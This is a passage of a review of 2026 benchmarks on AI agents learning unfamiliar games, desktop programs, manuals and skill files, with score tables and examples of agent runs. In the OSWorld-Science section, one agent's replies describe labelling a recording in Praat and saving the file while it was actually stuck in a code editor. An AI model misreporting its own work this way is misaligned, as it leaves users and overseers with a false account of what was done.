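There is also evidence that models could learn these games without special training, given better tools. *Schema* (2026) introduces a harness in which a model writes a program to represent the game and checks its predictions against what happens. Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol each cleared all 25 public games this way, compared with 14 and 15 respectively in their companies' own coding harnesses. The checking was important. In one run without it, the agent carried on for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. A system called Tycho had also scored 100% on the public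 games by the end of July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, whose results the foundation doesn't normally verify.

The public games were on the internet, which weakens this evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained on material about these games, and could recognise a game from its appearance even when the researchers removed its name. Harness designers could also study the public games.

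In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. The public games could be easier, or Sol could have seen them before. It is hard to tell which, because the foundation's documents conflict on which games are harder. Its paper describes the hidden games as much more difficult, while its testing policy states that the public games are harder than the semi-private set.

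Training on similar games therefore probably explains some of the rise in scores with the standard harness, though nobody outside the companies can say how much. It is unlikely to explain all of the rise, because changing the harness alone greatly affected the scores of models from earlier in the year.

### Learn2Play Bench

For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games and had agents play each one repeatedly, to see whether experience from one attempt improved the next. Many of the rules go against common sense. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't, so an agent that relies on what it already knows about offices will do badly.

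In each game, the player gets a description of the situation and a list of available actions, then a score at the end. In each of three independent trials, agents played the five hardest games ten times in a row and the others five times. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 100 is the best score they could establish or estimate for each game. They gave the five hardest games half the total weight.

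They compared eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, and tested two of these models in their own companies' harnesses as well. In this selection of the results, "peak" is the best score in a trial, averaged over the three trials, and "rise" is the average of the last two or three attempts minus the average of the first two or three:

| Player | Peak | Mean | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
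| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best person on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| All eligible people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

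The agents clearly learned. Repetition alone can't explain the improvement, because Opus 5 got slightly worse from attempt to attempt when the harness saved nothing between them.

The human score of 84.3 combines the best performances of different people. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the researchers used only the student with the highest peak. Picking the best of so many players also selects for luck, and the researchers did not select the agents' trials this way. The average student had a peak of 43.6 and a mean of 31.2, so Opus 5.5 did almost twice as well on both measures, though it could run code and the students couldn't.

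The best human players had one advantage over the agents: they tried more varied strategies. On games that stayed the same between attempts, successive sequences of moves were less alike for the top three people (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for agents running on Opus 5 (0.66). After a setback, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, although the human figure is based on only 39 cases.

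Agents were more inclined than human players to settle for a strategy that only partly worked. In a game about fusing gems, one Opus 5 agent told itself after a failed fusion never to combine gems of that grade, and kept repeating a plan that scored 426 out of a possible 791. But agents did better than human players where success depended on long calculations or many exact steps. In a game about predicting a machine's outputs, two of the top-scoring students had almost stopped testing the machine by their last attempts, while an Opus 5 agent wrote a program to search for the rule and scored 100.

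The games in Learn2Play Bench appeared after Astra's release, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained it on them. Astra's peak score in OpenCode is 19 points above Sol's, which suggests that its improvement extends beyond ARC-AGI-3. However, Sol made up most of that difference when run in OpenAI's Codex, and no one tested Astra there. Astra also leads Opus 5 by less than two points on Learn2Play Bench, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 it scored 62.7% to Opus 5's 30.2% in the standard harness. ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring exaggerates differences between agents, but the contrast still suggests that part of Astra's advantage is specific to the kind of game in ARC-AGI-3.

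### Raw records, written lessons and workflows

Li and colleagues also tested five ways of keeping experience between attempts, along with a stateless run for comparison. These are the gains in mean score:

| What the harness kept | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw record of earlier attempts | 11.6 | 16.1 | 6.8 |
| A prompt and helper program revised after each attempt (EvoTest) | 14.7 | 16.1 | 1.3 |
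| Written reflections (Reflexion) | 12.2 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| Short reusable lessons (ReasoningBank) | 8.7 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| Routines from successful attempts (Agent Workflow Memory) | 1.2 | 5.1 | −1.6 |

The raw record, the simplest method, did best on average. The researchers think this is because a summary can turn a mistaken idea into a rule, while the record keeps the evidence that would correct it. In the gem game, for example, an EvoTest agent tried a single fusion, which failed. Its revised prompt then forbade a range of other fusions the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked.

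This account is plausible, but the results don't establish it. With Opus 5, EvoTest and Reflexion both had slightly larger gains than the raw record, so a stronger model may write better summaries. These games are also short enough for most of the record to fit in the context, whereas a record of months of office work would not fit. The poor result for workflows is easier to explain, because Agent Workflow Memory ignores failed attempts, and an agent has a lot to learn from failure in a game with strange rules.

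Opus 5 and Kimi K3 did better in OpenCode than with any of the five methods. OpenCode lets the model decide when to look back at earlier results, run a calculation or check a plan, while the other methods follow a fixed procedure. GPT-5 Mini, the weakest model, did worse in OpenCode than with no memory in the simpler harness, so this freedom seems to help only models that are good enough to use it.

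### When the details change

In ten of the games, the characters, menus or layout change between attempts while the underlying rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved on these games with how fast they improved when every attempt used the same version. Much slower improvement when the games changed would suggest that an agent had only memorised its moves.

Opus 5 improved only slightly more slowly in the changing games, by 3.5 points per attempt instead of 4.1. Claude Sonnet 5 improved faster than Opus 5 when nothing changed, but it slowed more, from 4.9 to 2.2. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster in the changing games. The harness also made a difference here, as GPT-5.6 Sol slowed from 3.7 to 1.8 in OpenCode but did not slow in Codex. The comparison didn't include Opus 5.5 or Astra.

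Logs from one game, in which agents choose dishes for a king with hidden tastes, show the difference between the two kinds of learning. An Opus 5 agent compared the dishes the king had accepted and rejected, worked out a condition involving five features, and applied it to new menus, repeatedly scoring 100. A GPT-5 Mini agent noted that it should always serve the dish in the same position on the menu, and kept doing so after the menu changed. An agent that remembers where a button was, but not what it did, would fail similarly after a software update that moved the button.

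### Knowing a rule and planning with it

An agent can learn a rule correctly and still play badly. In a game about a haunted inn, the player assigns arriving guests to rooms and has to discover which arrangements are forbidden. An Opus 5 agent had written down that an actor must not have a room next to a scholar, and that guests with lanterns must stay out of the mirror room. It followed both rules, but it gave each guest the first room that was safe at the time, so no safe room remained when the last actor arrived.

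Before the next attempt, the agent noted that it needed to reserve rooms for guests with fewer options and changed its plan to do so. Its score rose from 100 to 115 out of a possible 200 or more. The guests were different the second time, so the higher score doesn't prove that the new plan was better.

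## Experiments in real programs the agent does not know

Invented games have only a few controls, while a real program can have hundreds of commands, most of them hidden in menus. It may also need a licence or a plug-in to be useful. Tests in real programs are closer to office and laboratory work, but they make it harder to separate what an agent learned from what it already knew.

### The failures of early 2026

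*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) reported one of the first such tests. Fifty of its 113 tasks have an "unseen UI", an interface that agents are unlikely to have met in training. Twenty of these are in Tableau, a data-visualisation program that rarely appears in agents' training data. The other 30 are in MiniWord, a text editor that the researchers wrote with an unusual layout and icons so that habits from other editors would help less. Agents were allowed 30 steps for each task, and most tasks took a practised person fewer than ten.

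The agents failed almost every task. The best of the five, CoAct-1, completed 5% of the Tableau tasks and 6% of the MiniWord tasks. Agent S3, a framework running on GPT-5, completed 3% and 2%, and OpenAI's specialised computer-use model completed none. The agents misread icons and often repeated the same wrong action until they ran out of steps. They were also slow, taking roughly 5 to 50 times as long as human experts across the benchmark. In Tableau, the experts averaged 16 seconds and CoAct-1 more than 15 minutes. But the experts had practised the tasks beforehand, so these times don't show how the agents would compare with a person new to Tableau.

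The same agents scored between 0 and 10% on the other 63 tasks, which were in two well-known programs, GIMP and LibreOffice, and needed long sequences of actions or very precise use of the mouse. The agents struggled with demanding work even in well-known programs, so the results don't show how much an unfamiliar interface lowered their scores. The results are best read as a record of early 2026, because much stronger models came out later that year.

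### Exploring a program in advance

Liu and colleagues also built an agent that explores a program before anyone gives it a task. It lists the menus and toolbars on the first screen, picks one and explores the options under it. After each action, a second model compares the screenshots from before and after. If the agent has completed a function, such as making text bold, it saves the steps as a skill with a note on when to use them. If it has only opened a menu, it continues into that menu. If something went wrong, it tries again a few times and then records the failure. It then restarts the program, replays its earlier clicks to return to the last unexplored option, and continues from there.

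This method, depth-first search, follows one branch to its end before starting another, so the agent has some complete skills even if it has to stop early. Exploring MiniWord involved 415 states. Exploration with GPT-5 cost about $20 to $50 per program, although in the larger programs the researchers limited it to the menus they expected to matter.

With its saved skills, an agent running on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B completed 25% of the Tableau tasks and 37% of the MiniWord tasks. The same model without them completed none. The gain is substantial, but the skills weren't the only difference from a stateless run. The researchers also trained a small planning model on what the agent had found in each program, and gave the agent a handmade library of precise mouse actions. Without the library, it scored 23% and 30%.

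Exploring with GPT-5 instead of the small model made no difference to these scores. The small model did the tasks in both cases, and it may not have been good enough to benefit from better skills.

The agent's average time in Tableau fell to 28 seconds, not far from the experts' 16, but mostly because the agent quit sooner. The average includes failed attempts, and the agent stops at once if a request matches something it failed to learn while exploring. Without that check, which does save users time, the average was 75 seconds.

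### Specialist scientific programs

By September 2026, much stronger models were available. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested 12 of them on 146 tasks in scientific software, including programs for drawing molecules, examining tissue samples and simulating fluid flow. Each model attempted each task once, usually with a limit of 100 steps, and could earn partial credit for an incomplete result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73.7%, Claude Opus 5 57.9%, GPT-6 Astra 57.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 50.1%. No other model scored above 32%.

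The averages conceal large differences between fields:

| Field | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 97% | 97% | 90% |
| Protein structure and spectroscopy | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Astronomy | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | 89% | 33% | 54% |
| Maps and satellite images | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Speech analysis | 78% | 10% | 100% |
| Chemistry | 44% | 39% | 6% |

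Some of these figures rest on very few tasks, with only three in astronomy and two in speech analysis. Chemistry has 43, enough to change the ranking. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that without chemistry, Astra would average about 79%, ahead of Opus 5 at about 66% but still behind Fable 5.1 at about 86%.

A fault in the test caused part of the trouble in chemistry. The instructions for 22 of the tasks were to use GChemPaint, a drawing program the researchers had not installed. They still counted the failures, because an agent could write the required file without it. But the missing program comes up in 76 of the 145 runs that delivered nothing on these tasks, so some agents probably wasted steps looking for it. In chemistry, the GPT models also often created an empty answer file and ran out of steps before filling it in.

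### Why most runs failed

The researchers examined 1,530 runs, covering all 12 models and every field except biology. Of these, 402 (26.3%) earned full credit. On 40 of the 128 tasks, no model earned full credit. The researchers could classify 1,100 failures and attribute them to the agent. In 400 of these, the agent produced a file with wrong content, and in 33 it produced a malformed file. In the other 667 it delivered no answer, and in 613 of those it had used up its steps or time.

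Most of these agents kept trying different things without finishing, and few just repeated themselves. A higher step limit might have helped some runs succeed, but probably not most. On 23 tasks in QuPath, a program for examining tissue images, Opus 5 averaged 57% when it finished within 20 steps and 3% when it used all 100.

The GPT-5.6 models often missed buttons because they saw a smaller copy of the 1920-pixel-wide screen and gave click positions measured on that copy. In a program called Mnova, GPT-5.6 Luna clicked 39 times on an empty spot beside an Install button. The clicks would have landed on the button if Luna had scaled up the coordinates. A developer could fix this by having the harness rescale the clicks, so the affected models' scores probably understate what they could do.

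In the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the problem at step 65. It corrected its clicks and opened the licence window, but then went back to the old coordinates and never finished the task. The harness showed a model only its last five screenshots and replies, so Sol's discovery had probably dropped out of its context.

One QuPath task required a harder kind of learning, because the agent had to download an extension and get QuPath to register it. Astra dropped the file onto the open QuPath window, and QuPath prompted it to choose where to store extensions. Astra then opened a menu to check that the new command was there before continuing. It finished in 31 steps with full marks.

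Opus 5 downloaded the same file but copied it into a folder where it guessed that extensions belonged, and QuPath never registered it. When Opus 5 opened the menu at step 19, the new command was missing. It restarted QuPath nine times in all, but the command was still missing at step 98. Fable 5.1 started similarly, restarting 13 times, but eventually typed the folder's path into QuPath's own dialog and finished at step 84. All three models had to discover how QuPath handles extensions. Opus 5 kept acting on its wrong guess for 79 steps after it had evidence against it, much as Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets in the ARC-AGI-3 game.

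### How much past the agent can see

If agents lose what they learn because old screens disappear, a longer history should help. The researchers tested this with Opus 5 on the 23 QuPath tasks:

| Recent screenshots kept | Partial score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2% | 52 |
| 3 | 47.7% | 36 |
| 5 | 44.1% | 27 |
| 10 | 57.0% | 22 |
| 15 | 50.2% | 23 |

Opus 5 scored higher with ten screenshots than with one, and needed fewer than half as many steps. The researchers think that with one screenshot it repeated actions it could no longer see. It also solved the extension task with ten or fifteen screenshots, but failed it with one, three and five.

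The differences between settings are suggestive but not statistically significant. Opus 5 ran each task only once per setting, and a single task is worth 4.3 points. Opus 5 also solved the extension task with five screenshots at maximum reasoning effort, so more memory isn't the only way to solve it. Still, the direction of the differences agrees with the ARC-AGI-3 results, where retaining a model's reasoning raised its score sharply. The standard five-screenshot harness may therefore have held back the stronger models.

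### Going round the unfamiliar program

The highest scores in OSWorld-Science are weak evidence that agents can learn scientific software, because the agents often avoided it. In nine of the 20 statistics tasks, the sign-in page for SAS, a commercial statistics package, was already open with the password saved. Of the 108 runs on these tasks, nine reached a working SAS session and one used SAS to produce its answer. Most agents opened a command line and wrote R or Python, which they knew well. Only ten of the 240 statistics runs used SAS's interface or RStudio, the usual desktop program for R.

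The tasks allowed this, and it was usually sensible. Fable 5.1 explained in one run that SAS would require uploading and downloading files, while R was already installed. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, kept using SAS on one task. It had the correct statistics on screen at step 82, but its budget ran out three steps later with no file saved, and it scored 8%. An employer who only wants the analysis done would prefer the agent that used R. But a 97% score in statistics shows that the agent can do statistics on a computer, not that it has learned SAS.

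Agents did much worse when they had to use the program itself. In the two speech tasks, they had to mark exact moments in a recording using Praat, a program for analysing speech, and were not allowed to use scripts. Fifteen of the 24 runs saved no file. In one, MiniMax M3 opened a code editor by mistake and stayed in it for dozens of steps, while its replies described labelling the recording in Praat and saving the result. Astra completed both tasks perfectly, in 9 and 27 steps, so the interface was usable. Two tasks are too few to show that Astra is generally better at such programs.

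### Two chemistry runs

An agent that uses its tools well can still fail if it checks its work badly. In one task, Opus 5 had to copy 17 variants of the HIV drug lenacapavir from a published table into a file. It found the table, enlarged the page and noticed that the variants shared a common core, so it encoded the core once and added the 17 parts that differed. It checked the columns against the table's footnote and used chemistry software to verify the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms. After 70 steps, all 17 rows were correct.

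In another task, Opus 5 had to reconstruct archangiumide, a large ring-shaped molecule, from a picture. It spent most of its 68 steps enlarging the image and mapping atoms by hand, then checked its answer by converting it to another format and back. The formula and the connections between atoms were right, but the three-dimensional arrangement was wrong, and the answer scored zero. The check missed the mistake because the conversions preserved it and Opus 5 never compared the result with the picture. An agent in an unfamiliar program runs the same risk when it confirms that a file exists, or that a saved number matches the number it typed, without confirming that the program measured the right thing.

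### What the models may have known already

The programs in OSWorld-Science are public, and many have manuals and tutorials online, so a model could have learned a lot about them in training. It may also know the science. In a Mnova task about identifying the signals of a known compound, Opus 5 wrote a complete answer from memory at step 2, before it had installed the program. That answer would have scored 70%. Opening the data and running the analysis raised the score to 75%, so most of the mark came from chemistry the model already knew.

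OSWorld-Science also does not test whether experience helps, because no agent returns to a program with notes from an earlier task. The main results include no human baseline, so they do not show how Astra's 31 steps to install a QuPath extension compare with the number a scientist new to the program would need. The results do show that the best agents of September 2026 could complete a large share of specialist tasks, but that their success in one scientific program was a poor guide to their success in another.

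### Newly written programs

A cleaner test of the operation claim uses programs that did not exist when the models were trained. In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write 182 desktop programs in twelve categories, such as image editors, spreadsheets, mail programs and music players. Programs in the same category had to differ in at least two aspects of layout, such as navigation or button placement. Another model then tested each program with mouse and keyboard, and the coding agents repaired what failed. The average share of tests passed rose from 54.9% to 91.5% over three versions. Each program cost about $71 to make.

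The researchers then wrote 120 tasks in twelve of these programs and compared models on them with 244 tasks from eight familiar programs in OSWorld. A model passed a task if it succeeded in any of three attempts:

| Model | Familiar programs (OSWorld) | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 70.8% |
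| Seed 2.1 Pro | 79.5% | 60.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 67.6% | 35.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 48.8% | 17.5% |

The two sets of tasks may not be equally hard, so the gaps between models are more informative than the change in any one model's score. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well in the new programs as in OSWorld's. EvoCUA-32B, a model specialised in computer use, was six points behind GPT-5.4 on OSWorld but 39 points behind in the new programs. One likely explanation is that the specialised models had learned a lot that was specific to OSWorld's programs, while the stronger general models had skills that carried over.

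There are other possible explanations. The new tasks include objects that the agent must leave alone, which may be especially hard for weaker models. GPT-5.5 also designed and wrote the programs, so their layouts may have suited GPT models, although that wouldn't explain Kimi's result. And a new spreadsheet works much like other spreadsheets, which may have helped the models. Even so, this is good evidence that several models from the first half of 2026 could operate programs they had never seen, at least when the programs were of a familiar type. These results are far better than the near-zero scores in MiniWord, though the tasks and step limits were different.

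### Where general software skill comes from

Jin and colleagues also used their programs for training. They recorded runs in the synthesised programs and trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to imitate them. They trained a second copy on the same number of runs in OSWorld's programs, and a third on both sets together. The scores again allow three attempts:

| Training runs | OSWorld | New programs |
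|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| Synthesised programs only | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| OSWorld programs only | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| Both | 58.6% | 47.5% |

The model that practised only in synthesised programs improved by almost 16 points in the real ones, more than three-quarters of the improvement from practising in the real programs. Averaged over single attempts, the two models' scores were even closer, at 46.8% and 48.1%. Practice in OSWorld's programs also raised the score in the synthesised ones, from 25.8% to 33.3%.

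Much of what makes an agent good at software is therefore general. It probably includes locating controls, noticing whether a click worked and recovering from mistakes, and an agent can learn these skills in programs that nobody uses. But the benefit varied between programs. In the Chrome browser, practice in synthesised programs raised the score from 28% to 59%, slightly more than practice in OSWorld did. In LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, it raised the score only from 28% to 32%, while practice in OSWorld raised it to 45%. The gap was similar in the presentation program. Working with spreadsheets may require more knowledge of the particular program, which general skills don't provide.

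This bears on Patel's objection that labs wouldn't need to train models to use Excel if the models could learn on the job. Training in one set of programs improves performance in others, so labs have a reason to pay for it even if no customer uses those programs. But all of this improvement came from changes to the weights before the test began. A model trained this way has less to learn from each new program, and its score doesn't show how well it learns the rest.

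### Four programs built for one agent

The synthesised programs imitate ordinary office software. The four competition programs in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, from November 2026, are much stranger. Running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, the agent used them to compete at workshops of the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV):

| Competition | The agent's task | Place | Score | Best other score |
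|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Select the part of a scanned room needed for an action, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that fit a description of their movement | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DialNav | Find a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.3 | not given |
| VLNVerse | Reach a destination in a 3D building from a description | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 |

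These are good results for an agent whose design stayed the same throughout, but its placings also depended on the programs it used. A less capable agent with the same programs might still have beaten competitors with weaker tools. The video program contains SAM 3, a specialist model that outlines an object after a click and follows it through the video. The room-scanning program suggests regions using a model trained on the same kind of scene. In DialNav, another model is given the destination and provides the directions.

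A second experiment better isolates the effect of the interface. On a sample of tasks from each competition, the researchers had the same model carry out the same operations through text commands instead of the screen. The scores differed by no more than four points, and the screen version did better in two of the four competitions. The unfamiliar interface therefore seems to have had little effect on the agent's accuracy. But the agent had written instructions for each program, so the experiment can't show how well it would have worked out the controls by itself.

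## Experiments with manuals, help text and skill files

The agent in the ECCV competitions started with written instructions for each program. Most software comes with some documentation, so an agent may be able to learn a tool by reading about it, with much less exploring.

The simplest case is a coding agent using an unfamiliar command-line tool. Suppose the chemist's molecular viewer has a text version called `molview`. The agent types `molview --help` and gets a list of options, including `--hbonds` to draw hydrogen bonds and `--out` to name the picture file. It tries `molview protein.pdb --hbonds --out picture.png`, but gets the error "no atoms selected". It finds `--select` in the list, adds `--select all` to the command and gets the picture. The agent has learned the selection rule in three commands, and the help text and error stay in its context for the next protein.

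Now suppose the agent also sets the distance limit with `--cutoff 3.5`, because chemists usually measure hydrogen bonds in ångströms. The tool reads the number as nanometres, which are ten times larger, and the help text doesn't mention units. This time the tool reports no error. It draws lines between atoms that are far apart, and the agent will discover its mistake only if it opens the picture and notices that there are far too many lines.

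### Looking things up in a manual

*Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, from October 2026, tests the use of manuals on a larger scale. Its system, MAGE, gives a program's official documentation to an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard. The researchers tested it with two small agents, UI-TARS-1.5 and EvoCUA, in five OSWorld programs and in Slack.

Slack's help pages alone have 2,045 sections, far too many to fit in a small model's context, so MAGE searches them. It converts the task and each section into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the five sections closest to the task. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, reads those sections and the first screenshot and writes a numbered plan, which the agent keeps in its context until the task ends. In one spreadsheet task, the agent without a plan repeated the same three clicks 16 times and ran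 out of steps. With a plan based on the manual, it pressed Ctrl+1 to open the formatting dialog and finished in five steps.

MAGE also uses the manual to train the agent beforehand. GPT-5.4 reads the manual section by section and writes up to two practice tasks for each, with the steps for completing them. Every task starts from a blank document, so GPT-5.4 adds a preparatory task where necessary, such as typing the numbers that the main task will format. The agent attempts each task several times with the steps provided, and GPT-5.4 judges the results. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in its better attempts. Across five of the programs, this took an average of 47 hours on three high-end GPUs and cost $38 in model fees.

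The full system improved both agents everywhere:

| Agent | Five OSWorld programs | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 36.8% | 26.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 with MAGE | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| EvoCUA | 47.5% | 32.7% |
| EvoCUA with MAGE | 53.7% | 51.3% |

The gains were larger in Slack, perhaps because the agents had seen less of it in training, although the Slack test has only 30 tasks.

These scores combine the effects of the plan and the training. To separate them, the researchers ran UI-TARS-1.5 with each part alone on 47 tasks in Calc, LibreOffice's spreadsheet program:

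| | No plan | Plan from the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 14.5% | 25.5% |
| Trained weights | 14.9% | 34.0% |

The plan added 11 points with no change to the model's weights. Training alone added almost nothing, but it added another 8.5 points when the agent also had a plan. The agent had practised with plans in view, so training may mainly have made it better at following them rather than taught it much about Calc. The split is approximate, because the plan-only and training-only scores each come from a single run and 8.5 points is only four tasks. The researchers didn't separate the two effects in Slack, where the agents probably had more to learn.

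Only the gain from the plan counts as learning on the job, because the training has to happen before the agent starts work. The manual didn't make up for a weak model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66% of the Calc tasks without a manual, while neither small agent completed more than 37% with MAGE.

### Applying new rules

A stronger model can read a whole long document, without a planner to select and condense it. *CL-bench* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, tests how well models apply what they have read. It puts everything the model needs in the prompt from the start. Berkeley's Continual Learning Bench, the source of the disguised Amazon database, is unrelated and tests whether experience with earlier problems helps with later ones.

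Experts wrote 500 of these prompts using material absent from the models' training data, such as a new system of rules or a complex procedure. They also wrote 1,899 tasks based on the prompts and 31,607 criteria for marking the answers, or about 17 per task. The prompts average around 10,000 tokens, and the longest reach 65,000.

The best model at launch in February 2026, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what Astra or Fable 5.2 could do.

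*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods of helping models with these tasks, and none did much better than supplying the full text. It also traced 95.5% of the detailed requirements it examined to the task or its document, usually to an explicit statement. The models therefore nearly always had the information they needed, but often failed to use all of it. An agent could fail in the same way with a complete and accurate manual in its context.

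### Skill files written by people

A skill file explains how to do one kind of job, whereas a manual describes everything a program can do. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skill files help agents on 87 command-line tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity. Most would take a specialist more than an hour. Each agent attempted every task three times with the files and three times without, and an automatic test checked whether it had succeeded. The files could contain expertise about a class of problems but not the answer to a particular one. The task instructions never mentioned the files, so the agent had to find the right one itself.

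The files raised the average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. All the models predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

One task was to use river data to identify places at risk of flooding. The skill file named the method that the US Geological Survey uses, the log-Pearson type III distribution, and included code to apply it. Agents passed 68.5% of the time with the file and 1.9% of the time without it, when they improvised their own statistics. They could already program and fit a distribution, but they needed the file to identify the one the profession expects.

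The files helped less where models already knew the field, adding 12 points in software engineering compared with 29 in natural science. Concise files raised scores much more than exhaustive ones, which added less than a point, but only five tasks had exhaustive files. The files lowered the score on 13 tasks, sometimes because they prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would have worked.

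An ordinary user would probably see a smaller benefit. The researchers chose skill files from the top quarter for quality, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their own scale, compared with 6.2 for public skill files generally. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) objects that nearly all the evidence for skill files comes from tests in which someone has picked the right file and the agent has no memory of earlier work. In practice, an agent chooses from whatever files are installed. Comparing SkillsBench scores from different papers can also mislead, because the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

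### Skill files written by models

*SkillsBench* also tested whether agents could write these files for themselves. A model inspected the task and its environment and wrote one or more skill files, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with only those files:

| Agent | No skill file | Written by the model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
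| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues audited, the agent never opened the skill files that agents had written, so those ten runs can't show whether the files were useful.

Agents' failure to open the files also can't explain why they scored lower than with no files. Missing runs could account for at most three points of the drop. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up its time writing the skill file before it started the task. That would explain a lower score there, but not in Codex or Gemini CLI, where the files were ready in advance. Part of the drop therefore has no clear explanation.

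The test was also hard for the models because they had to write the instructions before doing the job. In *Memento-Skills* (March 2026), the model writes them after practice instead. The agent runs on Gemini 3.1 Flash and starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web. After each practice question, a judge compares the agent's answer with the correct one. If the answer is wrong, the model works out which skill file contributed most to the error and rewrites it, or writes a new one if the old file keeps failing. The system then tests the revised file on an invented example and restores the old version if the new one fails.

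The researchers compared this with a system that retrieved skills and collected feedback in the same way but never rewrote a file. On test questions neither system had practised, rewriting raised the score from 52.3% to 66.0% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it raised the score from 17.9% to 38.7%.

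The exam result is more convincing, because the agent often reused a skill from one biology question on another. The GAIA questions had so little in common that most of the skills the agent had improved during practice were never used in the test, so it is unclear what produced the gain of nine questions out of 65.

So models can write useful skill files if they first practise and someone tells them which answers were wrong. An agent in an unfamiliar program rarely has correct answers to check its work against, but it may have weaker evidence of success, such as the before-and-after screenshots that OSExpert's agent used to build its skills.

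### Studying before the work arrives

An agent could also prepare for a program before anyone gives it a task. In *Machine Studying*, Li, Battle and Khattab call for tests of how much a system gains from this preparation. In their benchmark, StudyBench, agents must teach themselves a large software library using only its internal code before they receive questions and coding tasks. MIT CSAIL, where Khattab works, cites the codebase of a framework released after a model's training as one motivation. To learn such a library, the agent has to pick up names and conventions that it could not have seen before.

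Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Without a Syllabus*, applied the same idea to a wider range of material. Claude Opus 4.8 explored a set of files and tools without knowing what the tasks would be, and left behind notes, indexes or scripts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, then did the tasks with whatever Opus had left. In one version, Opus also had a small library of methods for studying. These are Haiku's average scores out of 100:

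| Material | No study | Opus studied unaided | Opus studied with the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps operated through tools (AppWorld) | 57.6 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Data files with instructions (DABStep) | 35.3 | 40.0 | 52.9 |
| A fictional law firm's documents (Harvey LAB) | 26.0 | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| Banking, law and consulting files (APEX-Agents) | 18.3 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| Office documents (OfficeQA) | 54.9 | 63.3 | 61.5 |
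| A collection of 100,195 documents (BCP-G) | 19.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |

Haiku did better in every case, which is strong evidence that models can write useful guidance without seeing the task. The AppWorld result is the most relevant to new software, since Opus had to work out a set of tools rather than just read documents. But Opus was writing for a weaker model, so some of the benefit may have come from what Opus already knew, and it might have gained much less from its own notes.

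Spending more on study didn't reliably raise scores, and the method of study made more difference. An automatic procedure that sorts documents into a hierarchy of topics scored 47.1 on the largest collection, far ahead of Opus, but on three of the other five collections Haiku scored lower with it than with no study.

Results from a different benchmark, also called *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggest that the hardest part is knowing which piece of the material applies. The benchmark gave models physics textbooks to learn from, then tested them on 90 olympiad problems. Opus 4.7 solved 40.0% on its own. With three methods of preparing in advance, all based on textbook exercises with answers, it solved 33.3%, 41.1% and 43.3%. It solved 63.3% when it received guidance on each problem that named the relevant textbook concepts and the order in which to use them.

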